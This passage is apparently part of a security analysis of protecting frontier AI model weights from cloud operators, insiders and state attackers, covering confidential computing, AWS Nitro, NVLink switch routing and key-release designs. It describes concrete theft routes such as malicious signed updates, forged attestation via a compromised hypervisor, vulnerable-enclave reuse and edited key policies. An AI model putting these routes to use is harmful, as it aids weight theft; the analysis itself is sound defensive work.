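Everyone in this exchange mainly discussed theft by a rival company, whereas SL5 concerns a top-tier state attacker. Most of the deterrents are much weaker against a state. A foreign intelligence service has no share price that could fall, and its government protects its officers. Criminal law still deters a technician the service wants to recruit, because the police can usually arrest that person. The service has to overcome the technician's fear of prosecution with money, ideology or threats.

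A recruited technician also has much less power than Habryka's executive, who could have logs altered and supervisors sent elsewhere. The operator, like the lab, wants to prevent the theft, and the technician has to get past its guards, cameras and managers. The compensating controls that Kasten described are therefore far more effective against a technician than against a dishonest executive.

A government with legal authority over the operator could order it to cooperate in stealing the weights and forbid it to tell the lab. The government would then have all the access of the executive in Habryka's argument, and the operator would be legally required to help rather than punished for it.

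| | Operator's executive steals for the company | State recruits one technician | State compels the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does criminal law deter the theft? | Yes, strongly | It deters the technician but not the state | No, if local law permits the order |
| Does fear of scandal deter it? | Yes | Very little | Very little, if the order stays secret |
| Can the attacker override the operator's controls? | Probably | Not without more recruits | Probably |
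| Who supplies the technical skill? | A company team of uncertain ability | A leading intelligence service | An intelligence service and the operator's engineers |

A top-tier state attacker has the staff and time to recruit more than one technician. If a site requires two people in the room, the state can try to recruit both, as well as the engineer who reviews the logs. It can also place its own agents in junior jobs and wait for the operator to promote them. With enough recruits in the right positions, a state could gain nearly as much control as the executive has.

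However, each extra recruit raises the attacker's risk of exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five people reports an approach from a foreign service. The chance that nobody reports falls from 80 percent after one approach to 33 percent after five. Rules that force an attacker to recruit several people who work separately are therefore valuable, provided the operator follows them.

A state can also recruit technicians at a data center that a lab runs itself. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded state-compromised insiders among the company's own employees from the threats it claimed to protect against. Renting makes the risk of recruitment harder for the lab to measure but doesn't always increase it, since a large operator may vet technicians better than a young lab does.

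A lab's exposure to legal compulsion depends more on where its weights are stored than on who owns the data center. A government can pressure a lab's own subsidiary as easily as a compute provider. But a lab that sells its model through a cloud's many regions may place weights in countries where it would never have built a data center. Keeping the most valuable models out of those regions would reduce this exposure, even if the cloud provider still owned the data centers.

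The argument therefore still holds, in a modified form, when the attacker is a state. The weights are still readable inside the machine, and a state's specialists should be at least as good as a company's at extracting them. The premise about a disloyal executive becomes the claim that a state can recruit or compel enough of the operator's staff to get time alone with a machine. Deterrence does little to prevent this. A lab would need either hardware that protects its contents from the people who handle it, or controls on the operator's staff that it can check itself.

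### What the labs' policies now promise

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, no longer has the clause on documenting security in third-party environments. The executive responsible for the policy must still check that major contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. The policy's recommendations on insiders mention "employees and contractors", including the chief executive. An Amazon technician might count as a contractor on a generous reading, but the policy doesn't explicitly include cloud providers' staff.

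Anthropic's risk reports do not resolve the ambiguity that Habryka complained about either. The February report still includes corporate espionage in the scope of ASL-3 and excludes sophisticated insiders. It defines those insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, without mentioning operators' staff. The August report makes the same distinction, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

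Both reports list ten safeguards for the weights, most of which seem aimed at outsiders and Anthropic's own staff. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems that hold them. Another safeguard stops anyone from writing the weights to storage outside approved locations, but it relies on the cloud's own tools, so it would probably not stop someone who controls the cloud's software. The public version of the August report redacts caveats on six of the ten safeguards, as ai.rud.is notes, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

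Anthropic has also changed what it promises about security against states. Version 2.2 of its policy called for at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by state-level attackers, once a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic now recommends instead that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 at a similar threshold, and says it cannot commit to this alone. Its own plan at that point includes "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched these projects, but none of this commits it to SL5 on either rented machines or its own.

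The new policy also contains a form of deterrence. Its recommendations would not require developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could stop counting them as potential thieves. But the regime would not protect Anthropic from an employee of one of those companies who worked for a state outside it.

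OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, according to Anthropic (2026). Deciding who counts as an insider is simpler for Google DeepMind because its parent company runs its own data centers. When a Google model runs there, the technicians and researchers work for the same corporate group, so a single security department can set the rules for both.

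According to ai.rud.is's summary, the August report warns that Anthropic's exposure increases as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security. The report also predicts that the incentive to steal weights will rise. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its models through ordinary accounts, or to copy their abilities by collecting their answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

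## Which parts of an operator's cluster a tenant must trust

To protect its weights from an operator, a lab must first know which of the operator's machines and employees could defeat the protection. These make up the trusted computing base. If the goal is that nobody copies the weights, the lab can test whether a component belongs in the base by supposing that an attacker controls it completely while everything else in the cluster works as designed. The component is in the base if the attacker could then take the weights, but not if the attacker could only halt the work or get a file that nobody can decrypt.

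Which parts a tenant must trust depends on the design. The tenant must trust a disk array that holds readable weights, but no longer has to once it encrypts the files and keeps the key elsewhere. A rule that two people must be present means the tenant doesn't have to trust either person alone, although the two together can still break the protection.

A person or component is "trusted" in this sense if they are in a position to compromise the weights, however likely they are to do so. A technician who works alone on an unprotected server is trusted even if he would willingly sell the weights. "Trustworthy" means unlikely to fail or betray the tenant. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), uses the word more narrowly, for hardware and software whose authenticity the user can verify. Such checks catch counterfeits and altered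 code, but genuine firmware can still have a serious flaw.

A lab can shrink the trusted base or make what remains in it more trustworthy through vetting, audits and inspection. The compensating controls that Kasten defended make an operator more trustworthy, while a zero-trust design would remove the operator from the base. Where possible, removing the operator provides better evidence for SL5, because engineers can examine a design, but nobody can measure the loyalty of several thousand employees.

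### Inside the server

The lowest layer a tenant must trust is the accelerator. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the arrangement on the H100, from the older Hopper generation. It gives evidence that only one small processor inside the chip can reach the key, and that the chip signs its attestation reports with another key from the same hierarchy. The operator never holds either key. However, someone who stole the keys with which NVIDIA certifies its chips could make a fake accelerator pass attestation, and the lab's key management system would then send it the key to the weights. A tenant cannot avoid trusting the chip maker, and neither can a lab that owns its site.

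This separation between operator and maker disappears when the operator designs the chips. Google develops its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium accelerators, and Amazon's Nitro hardware also provides isolation and attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a cloud must guarantee that the private key at the root of its attestation has not leaked. If the operator controls that key, a technician still can't forge an attestation report, but the company's leadership might be able to order a forgery.

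Many rented accelerators offer ordinary tenants no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a software test for these chips. The test measures how long each of a chip's processing units takes to reach each region of memory. The pattern of timings is a stable fingerprint of the individual chip, and together with network measurements it lets the tenant check the chip's identity, class and rough location. The test could expose an operator who quietly swapped machines or moved the work to another country, but it does not check for altered firmware or a hidden probe.

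Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centers. Malicious firmware has high privileges and survives replacing the disk or reinstalling the operating system. An earlier customer who rented the whole machine could have planted it. NVIDIA's accelerators limit the danger by running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so an operator can install NVIDIA's releases but not its own firmware. The tenant must still trust code that outsiders cannot read. Gu and colleagues had to infer how it works by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip. They found that some bookkeeping data in those messages traveled unencrypted. A hostile host could guess what type of command the tenant was issuing, and could reorder, repeat or drop commands. It took specialists to find this problem, which they reported to NVIDIA. The commands' contents stayed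 encrypted.

An attacker can get in more easily through the baseboard management controller, the small processor used for remote repairs. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a technician who logs in to it can use the server as if a monitor and keyboard were plugged into it, and can also update firmware. On an unprotected machine, that access is enough to start an altered operating system and copy the weights. In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell accelerators block every path from the controller to the tenant's data, report only anonymous readings about the card's health, and disable the debugging port. An attacker who has taken over the controller can then interrupt the tenant's work but can't read the data.

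A compromised hypervisor or host operating system can normally read everything in a tenant's virtual machine. Intel and AMD sell processors that prevent this by encrypting the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor doesn't have. The tenant must then trust Intel or AMD instead of the operator's hypervisor. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found security flaws in these protections. Fixing such flaws requires updates to the processor's internal code, which the operator installs on rented machines. The tenant can check the version in the attestation report and refuse to send its keys to an unpatched machine.

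The tenant must still trust its own virtual machine, because it handles readable weights on their way to the accelerator. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into it also defeats the accelerator's protection. A lab that rents bare metal doesn't have to trust the operator's hypervisor, but it still needs a confidential virtual machine to use NVIDIA's protection, because the accelerator's confidential mode works only together with the processor's.

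### Between servers

The network cards in an AI cluster run their own software, and many can read or write another server's memory without involving its main processor. The cluster needs this for speed, but an attacker who controls the card on an unprotected server could copy the weights out of memory. Confidential virtual machines block outside devices from their private memory, so the lab has to encrypt data before the card receives it. The lab then no longer has to trust the card or the operator's switches and cables beyond it.

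Confidential computing has not been shown to work at the scale of frontier training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests running and training models under full protection on a single server with eight accelerators. It leaves out traffic between servers, which it describes as structurally harder to handle in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack with the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system, but the largest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of accelerators. For a training run of that size, a lab today would probably have to choose between trusting the operator's network and accepting a slowdown for which nobody has published measurements.

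The scheduler, part of the operator's control plane, decides which job runs on which machine. An attacker who controls it could start their own program next to the weights. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a way to remove the scheduler from the components a tenant must trust in clusters that use Kubernetes, the most common scheduling software. Every machine carries a signed list of approved programs and rejects all others, even if the scheduler assigns them. A separate attested service controls the release of decryption keys. The control plane can still refuse to run a job or shut one down. The design suits the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where a customer cannot inspect the control plane. The paper comes from a company that develops such a system, and it describes an architecture without reporting the results of any attack on it.

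Storage is the layer a tenant can most easily avoid trusting. Training jobs frequently save checkpoints that contain the current weights, so a storage administrator could collect many copies. Encrypting the checkpoints with a key the operator can't use solves this, but the lab has to encrypt every copy, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that one insecure backup can undo the protection of a running model.

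Updates are harder, because a malicious update arrives with a valid signature and can reach every machine at once. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a software library that many AI developers use, through a malicious package it depended on. A lab can build and sign everything that runs inside its own virtual machines. Any unapproved change then alters the measurement in the attestation report, and the keys stay locked. The lab no longer has to trust the operator's update system, but it must still trust its own and those of the firmware makers. If the lab takes weeks to approve a firmware release, it also runs a version with known flaws in the meantime.

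### The building and its staff

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) based on input from 21 experts, describes two ways a thief could exploit a data center's building, including its power and cooling equipment. Attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. They can also infer secrets such as encryption keys by measuring a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. IAPS judged that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such measurements, and that proprietary designs make the hardware difficult for independent researchers to study.

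If someone can recover a key this way, the operator's power and monitoring systems belong in the trusted base, even though they never handle the weights. Filters and shielding reduce the leakage, and the SL5 Standard requires shielded racks, but someone has to install them and keep them intact. An owner buys power equipment from much the same suppliers as an operator, but can choose and inspect it, while a tenant usually has to use what is already in the building.

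The people with physical access to the cluster are the hardest for a tenant to avoid trusting. NVIDIA's white paper covers basic physical attacks, such as attaching a recording device to the connection between processor and accelerator, but explicitly excludes sophisticated ones. The C8s design treats whoever runs the hypervisor as hostile, but trusts whoever has physical control of the hardware not to probe the memory connections, swap memory modules or use debugging ports. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that in a cloud one company usually fills both roles.

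That division makes sense against a software administrator who never enters the machine hall. It doesn't help against the attacker in Habryka's argument, an executive who can send a team to the server, or against a state that has recruited the technicians. Confidential computing therefore removes most of the operator's software from the trusted computing base, but the tenant must still trust the people who can physically open the server.

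### A switch fabric the tenant cannot check

The accelerators in one server exchange data over links that run through switches. NVIDIA calls the links NVLink and the switches NVSwitch. A program called Fabric Manager fills in the switches' routing tables, which determine where each switch sends the data it receives.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, examined the arrangement on a Blackwell server with eight B300 accelerators. The operator's host system runs Fabric Manager, which can divide the accelerators among tenants in groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants side by side with two accelerators each. When the operator set up the isolation honestly, each tenant saw only its own pair. In a test of one such pair, the accelerators exchanged data at 510 gigabytes a second.

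A tenant has much less evidence if the operator is dishonest. It can verify its own virtual machine, the accelerators' attestation reports and confidential mode, and the state of the links as seen from inside the virtual machine, but not which Fabric Manager program the operator is running, how it is configured, or what the routing tables contain.

A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so the tenant splits it across several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Some training methods also send the weights themselves over the links between them. An operator who altered the routing tables might be able to direct this traffic to a device outside the tenant's group.

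Encryption should prevent the operator from reading data sent between accelerators. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* states that Blackwell's link encryption places the switches outside the trusted computing base. If the encryption is sound, misdirected data are useless to whoever receives them, and the gap that Yin and Wang found does not by itself let anyone steal weights. But the tenant has no other protection if the encryption fails. For example, if a flaw let Fabric Manager influence which accelerators share keys, the tenant could not check the routing tables to see whether anyone had exploited it. Asad and Grunseid measured how much the link encryption reduces speed, but they assumed it was secure.

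The older Hopper servers have the opposite weakness. The tenant receives all eight accelerators and their switches, and attestation covers the configuration of both, according to NVIDIA, but the traffic between the accelerators is unencrypted. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic, but added that equipment for decoding the proprietary links may be difficult to obtain. That would stop most thieves, but a top-tier state attacker could probably build the equipment itself.

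One remedy is to rent the whole server and run Fabric Manager inside the lab's own virtual machine. The cloud company Ubicloud describes this setup for servers with eight B200 accelerators. When tenants share a server, a separate virtual machine controls the switches and the tenants cannot see them, according to the documentation for the cloud software OpenNebula. A frontier lab fills whole servers anyway, so it would give up little by refusing to share. On the B300 system that Yin and Wang tested, however, the host ran Fabric Manager for accelerator groups of every size, and a bug in Fabric Manager kept them from running work on all eight accelerators together.

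Yin and Wang propose a remedy that would also work on shared servers. The operator would move Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that tenants can attest, so that each tenant could see which version was running. Fabric Manager would then sign the routing tables. Before releasing the key to its weights, the lab would check that every route from its accelerators stayed within its own group. The switches would also have to prove that they had loaded the signed tables, because the operator could otherwise show the tenant one set and use another. That proof would have to come from NVIDIA's hardware, so the remedy would replace trust in the operator with more trust in NVIDIA, which tenants already have to trust.

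Yin and Wang had the B300 server for a limited time and ran most of their tests on it only once. This weakens their speed measurements more than their account of the gap, which follows from what a tenant can inspect on the system.

### What owning the site would change

Someone who owned the cluster would also have to extend much of the trust in this inventory. The table separates that trust from what renting adds, assuming that the tenant uses the best measures described above.

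| Layer | Trust an owner also bears | What renting still adds |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and its signing keys | Chip maker | Nothing, unless the operator designs the chip |
| Firmware | Chip and server makers | The operator can delay updates |
| Management controller | Its maker and the lab's own administrators | The operator can interrupt work |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Processor maker | The operator can interrupt work |
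| Network between servers | Equipment makers | The operator sees traffic patterns, and may see data if encryption is too slow to use |
| Switch fabric inside a server | NVIDIA | An unverified Fabric Manager, unless the lab runs its own |
| Scheduler and control plane | Software makers and the lab's own administrators | The operator can refuse or stop jobs |
| Storage | The lab's own administrators | The operator holds encrypted copies |
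| Update pipeline | Software and firmware makers | Little, if the lab signs its own software |
| Building systems | Equipment suppliers | The operator chooses the equipment and could measure power use and emissions |
| Staff at the site | The lab's own technicians and guards | The operator's technicians and guards take their place |

Interruptions are expensive, but they don't expose the weights. For protection against theft, renting mainly adds the need to trust the building and its staff, and the network wherever encryption is too slow.

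The technical measures mostly transfer trust from the operator to a hardware maker. A tenant gains from this because it already depended on the maker and now depends on one party fewer. Buying the site would therefore add little protection in those layers for a lab. An owner who runs ordinary unprotected servers must trust every administrator, whereas a careful tenant with confidential computing may have to trust almost none. To do better than that tenant, the owner would have to use the same technology to guard against its own employees.

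A simple model combines the two kinds of trust. Suppose that, over some period, an attacker has a chance *v* of succeeding through a hardware or software vendor, *o* through the operator, and *s* through the lab's own staff if the lab runs the site itself. If the routes are independent, a tenant's risk is *v* + (1 − *v*) × *o*, and an owner's is *v* + (1 − *v*) × *s*. Renting therefore adds (1 − *v*) × (*o* − *s*) to the risk.

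Suppose, for illustration, that *v* is 10 percent, *o* is 5 percent and *s* is 3 percent. The tenant's risk is then 14.5 percent and the owner's 12.7 percent, so renting adds 1.8 percentage points. If the operator vets and supervises its people better than the lab would, *o* is smaller than *s* and renting reduces the risk. If *v* is large, the choice between renting and owning makes little difference, because the attacker can come in through the vendor in both cases. The assumption of independence fails where the operator also makes the chips, since a government that compels such a company gains both routes at once.

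With the hardware on sale today, a lab must place some trust in the operator as long as the operator's employees can reach running machines. Accelerators that reliably destroyed their secrets when someone opened or probed them would come close to removing that need, by shifting the remaining trust to the chip maker as well. Even then, the lab would need to know that the hardware resists measurements from outside the case.

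The lab could instead replace the operator's people with its own by leasing a hall, installing its own machines and network equipment, and posting its own guards and technicians there. The operator would then supply little more than electricity, cooling and the outer walls, and the lab might hardly need to trust it. But the lab would then be running the site itself and would have to trust its own staff instead. Where the operator still runs the cluster, the part of its operation that the lab must trust can shrink to a small group of people with physical access. Whether owning the cluster would be more secure then depends on whether the lab could choose and watch such a group any better.

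## Clouds designed to keep their own staff out

On an ordinary server, at least one administrator can log in with full rights, read the memory and copy any file. A cloud company can instead design its servers so that no such login exists. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has done this since 2017 with its Nitro System, the design a commenter cited against Habryka. All of AWS's modern rented machines now use Nitro. If it works as AWS describes, a lab no longer has to trust most of AWS's administrators, but it must still trust the people who build Nitro and those who can physically open the servers.

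### How Nitro removes the administrator

Cloud servers traditionally run the operator's management software on the same processors as the customers' programs, and administrators log in to it to fix problems. AWS's Nitro System moves most of that software onto separate hardware. *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the Spanish edition of an outside review, describes the system's three parts. Nitro cards are AWS-designed devices that handle storage, networking and overall control of the server, separate from the main board, which holds the processor and memory. A security chip checks the firmware at startup and blocks unauthorized changes, which should also stop one customer from leaving altered firmware behind for the next. The third part is a stripped-down hypervisor with no command line and no equivalent of the all-powerful "root" account.

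Staff still have to restart, repair and update the servers. According to AWS, even operators with the highest privileges can do this only through a limited set of administrative interfaces, none of which gives access to customer data. An operator first obtains a token, a pass that covers particular tasks on particular machines and soon expires. The server itself checks the token before acting. Quotas limit how many machines one person can affect in a given period. AWS logs every request and monitors the logs for suspicious patterns. The design includes no emergency procedure for switching off the protections.

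AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro's components also never start an outgoing connection during normal operation. They wait for a command from a defined list, carry it out and return the result. A malicious operator could still interrupt a customer's work, and Redford and Kuan compare the potential damage to that of a small hardware failure.

### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in late 2022 to assess these claims, and NCC published its report in May 2023. Redford and Kuan interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer. They also read internal design documents and threat models, which AWS kept on its own system and did not let them copy.

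NCC's reviewers examined seven claims. The first four are that AWS employees cannot log in to the host server, reach customer content through an administrative interface, read content on encrypted storage or read encrypted network traffic. The other three are that AWS requires authorization for every use of an administrative interface, that it always logs that use, and that servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly. The reviewers concluded that the design fully supports all seven. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes NCC as having "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" AWS's claims.

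The reviewers judged the design and did no practical testing. They said they could not vouch that what AWS had told them was accurate or that the real system matched the documents. They also left several parts of the system out of scope.

| Outside the review | Why it matters to a lab |
|---|---|
| The wider control plane of EC2, AWS's machine rental service | It sends the commands that create, change and delete the lab's machines |
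| The hypervisor, the firmware and the software on the Nitro cards | A flaw or hidden function here could expose the lab's memory |
| The Nitro cards themselves | The lab's storage and network traffic passes through them |
| The data center and its physical security | People inside can reach running machines |

The exclusion of the hypervisor and firmware is probably the most important for a lab, because the limits on the administrative interfaces depend on that code to enforce them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted in their 2025 paper that outsiders can find it hard to verify an operator's limits on its own staff. They then cited the NCC report as third-party verification of Nitro's limits, but that description is too strong because the study involved no testing.

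Newer evidence fills only some of the gaps. NCC Group's *AWS EKS Security Claims* (2025) announced another AWS-commissioned architecture review, this one on whether AWS employees can reach customer content in the company's managed Kubernetes service. That service runs on top of Nitro, so the review is unlikely to settle doubts about the hypervisor or the cards. Wilson (2026), an AWS vice president, listed four items as independent validation of Nitro in the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*. Two are AWS's own white papers, one is its service terms, and only the fourth, the 2023 NCC review, comes from outside the company.

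AWS has also begun to verify parts of Nitro with mathematical proofs. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program within the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, and Wilson reported 330,000 lines of proof the next year. The proofs establish that the program behaves as specified and prevents anyone unauthorized from reading or changing a virtual machine's private data. Unlike tests, which check only selected cases, a proof covers every sequence of events that its model allows.

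The proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler correctly turns source code into a runnable program. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that they cover only the core operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The engine is available on servers built around Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

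### Accelerators and model serving

A lab's weights are on accelerators for most of the time they are in use, and AWS says Nitro protects these too. AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company as saying that no Amazon employee has a mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator. The company named its own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several kinds of GPU server. Wilson repeated the general claim in 2026.

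The claim is plausible, because the accelerators belong to servers on which Nitro already keeps administrators out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design of this type that protects the whole virtual machine, including any attached accelerator. They warn that this exposes more software to attack than a smaller enclave would, and say the operator has to disable the accelerator's debugging and monitoring functions, which could otherwise reveal its memory. The NCC report does not mention accelerators, and Saidi announced the proofs only for Graviton5. The guarantee for Trainium therefore rests on statements by AWS, which also designs the chip.

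In December 2025, AWS described a similar approach for Mantle, the software that serves models to customers. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a short post by the system's lead engineer, explains that Mantle has no remote-login programs or serial consoles and that every software update needs a valid signature. The parts of Mantle that handle model weights run on machines with attestation from NitroTPM, a Nitro security module that signs a record of the software a machine has loaded.

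Mantle is the engine behind Amazon Bedrock, and AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that all Bedrock models benefit from Mantle's design. According to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, these models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so AWS already relies on this design to keep its staff away from a frontier lab's weights.

Bedrock runs each lab's models in an account that belongs to the service and that the lab cannot enter. This keeps customers' prompts private from the lab but also prevents the lab from inspecting the machines that hold its weights. The Mantle post does not specify whether labs receive the attestation records or who has to approve an update. A lab that rents EC2 machines directly can build its own attestable system, and AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how to configure one that also shuts out the lab's staff.

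Google and Microsoft offer confidential virtual machines, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list alongside Nitro. These products rely mainly on AMD's and Intel's memory encryption to make the data unreadable to an administrator on the host, whereas Nitro is designed to keep the administrator out altogether. A company other than the cloud provider can also sign the evidence that the protection is on, while with Nitro, AWS supplies both the protection and the evidence.

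### Three attackers

Suppose a technician with high administrative privileges tries to copy a lab's weights. Under Nitro, he has no way to log in to the server, read its memory or move the contents to another machine. He can restart the server, but this would leave a log entry and would not give him the weights. The data on any disk he removes are encrypted, and a tamper-resistant chip protects the keys that Nitro's hardware uses. Nitro is strong against this attacker as long as he works through software or steals storage.

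He might instead open the running server and probe its hardware, which Nitro's login restrictions do not prevent. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says the company strictly controls physical access at the perimeter and at building entrances. Those controls may work well, but they are the usual data center guards and locks, and NCC did not assess them.

A group that includes the engineers who write and sign Nitro's software is much more dangerous. The administrative interfaces can't copy memory because nobody has programmed them to, and this group could add a command that does. Redford and Kuan judged that AWS's development rules would prevent a malicious person, even one with a Nitro developer's access, from introducing unauthorized functions. The rules require peer review and several separate steps to release a change. But if the author, the reviewers and the people who authorize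 the release are all in the group, they can follow every rule and still release malicious code.

An engineer working alone might also succeed by writing a deliberate flaw that looks like an honest mistake, since reviewers sometimes miss those. The proofs help here because a flaw that broke isolation in the verified code should make a proof fail. They do not cover the firmware on the Nitro cards or operations that AWS has not yet verified.

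NCC's confidence rested partly on incentives. Redford and Kuan argued that AWS employees have no reason to want access to customers' data, and that such access would conflict with the company's business goals. This argument is convincing for a retailer's sales records but less so for a rival's model weights, since Amazon also develops AI models. It does not apply to an engineer who secretly works for a foreign state.

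A state could also break into the systems that build and sign Nitro's updates, without recruiting anyone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who alter a supplier's source code or swap hardware before it reaches the data center. Nitro servers would accept a malicious update because its signature would be genuine. AWS can update systems in the background without affecting customers' work. Liguori presents this as an advantage, but it also means that a lab might not notice a malicious update or have a chance to refuse it.

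Attestation would not reliably expose the attack either. In Nitro Enclaves, AWS's isolated environments for sensitive data, the hypervisor supplies the attestation document. A compromised hypervisor could therefore supply a normal-looking document, and the lab would release its keys.

Two features of Nitro make such an attack riskier for the attacker. The design does not let anyone give a single server its own version of the software, so the attacker would probably have to send the malicious code to many servers, where AWS's engineers would have more chances to find it, even if it stayed inactive everywhere except on the lab's machines. Nitro's components also never start outgoing connections, so any that did would stand out to someone watching the network.

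If a government orders AWS to make the change, these obstacles mostly disappear, because AWS's own engineers would help. In its review, NCC explicitly gave no assurance about changes that AWS later chooses to make or has to make.

### What a tenant can verify

Nitro closes the insider route open to the most people, because a large cloud has far more administrators than engineers who write its lowest-level code. A state that could once have bribed one administrator now has to corrupt a specialized team, break into a guarded pipeline or get someone physical access to the hardware. A lab might find this hard to match on its own site, because ordinary commercial hypervisors would give the lab's administrators full access.

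As a compromise, the lab could run AWS's system in its own building. AWS sells Nitro-based hardware for this, called Outposts. The lab would then control physical access and choose the guards, but still depend on AWS's software and updates.

The lab cannot directly check the guarantee in any of these arrangements. It can verify the software it loads into its own virtual machine, but, like the cloud's staff, it cannot log in to the host, and it cannot see who signed the latest firmware or what the firmware does. Wilson's own slides state that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". AWS's service terms include its restrictions on operator access, but they give the lab no way to discover a breach.

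AWS could let outsiders check more of its guarantee. Outsiders who can read the source code still need to know that the servers run that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds for software inside an enclave, so that each party can compile the source and get an identical program. AWS could do the same for the hypervisor and the card firmware, and have the hardware report which version is running beneath each customer's machine, signed with a key that AWS's staff cannot reach. Saidi's post commits AWS to only one of these steps, opening the Isolation Engine's code and proofs to inspection. Until AWS takes the others, a lab facing a top-tier state attacker has to take the integrity of AWS's engineers and update pipeline largely on trust.

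## Encryption keys held by the lab

A lab that cannot verify its operator's staff or software can still upload its weights only in encrypted form and keep control of the key. A key management system (KMS) releases the key when a machine proves that it is running software the lab has approved. But once the machine has decrypted the weights to run the model, controlling the key no longer protects them.

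### How a machine gets the key

The usual method is envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a key-encryption key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The lab stores the wrapped data key alongside the weights. Only the key-encryption key has to stay in the KMS, which receives the short wrapped key and unwraps it, so it never handles terabytes of weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for releasing the data key to a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the operator's machine. It works roughly as follows:

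1. The operator's machine starts a TEE with a loader program inside and copies in the encrypted weights. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy of it could extract them.
2. The loader generates a one-time pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can decrypt it.
3. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the public key and a fingerprint of the software in the TEE.
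4. The loader sends the document and the wrapped data key to the KMS. The operator's programs carry the messages, because the TEE has no network connection of its own.
5. The KMS checks the document, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back.
6. The loader decrypts the data key with its private key and then decrypts the weights.

The operator relays every message but cannot read the data key. If it replaces the public key with its own, the hardware's signature no longer matches and the KMS rejects the request.

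The security of the exchange depends on how carefully the KMS checks the document. In the C8s design for Kubernetes clusters, Asad and colleagues list five checks. The signing key must trace back to the chip maker, the signature must be valid, the software must be on an approved list, the firmware must be recent enough, and the document must contain a random number just issued by the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old document. A KMS should also refuse a TEE running in debug mode, which would let the operator watch the program run.

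The lab also has to keep the approved list up to date. If it retires a loader because of a security flaw but forgets to remove it from the list, an attacker can start the old version, receive the key and use the flaw to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

A lab can verify attestations itself before releasing its keys. In the version of C8s that Asad and colleagues recommend, the owner of the weights runs a service that independently verifies each attestation and can refuse to release any key. The cluster's key service passes along only encrypted keys. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) applies the same principle to adapters, small sets of extra weights that customize a model. The adapter's owner checks the platform, the application and the connection before sending the decryption key.

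### Three places for the KMS

The most convenient key management service (KMS) is the operator's own, used through the lab's cloud account. Such services can enforce attestation with little work by the lab. AWS, for example, returns the data key encrypted to the public key in the attestation document and leaves the plaintext key field empty.

The weak point is the policy that controls who can use the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over a lab's administrator account on AWS. The thief finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, edits the policy to give himself decryption rights and sends a decryption request to the key management service. He doesn't have to break any encryption or forge an attestation, and he needs no help from anyone at the operator. AWS keeps its standard keys in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules,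 but a thief who can get a decryption request approved doesn't need to extract the key.

The operator also has physical and network access to the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the operator could use this access to bypass the policies and decrypt the weights.

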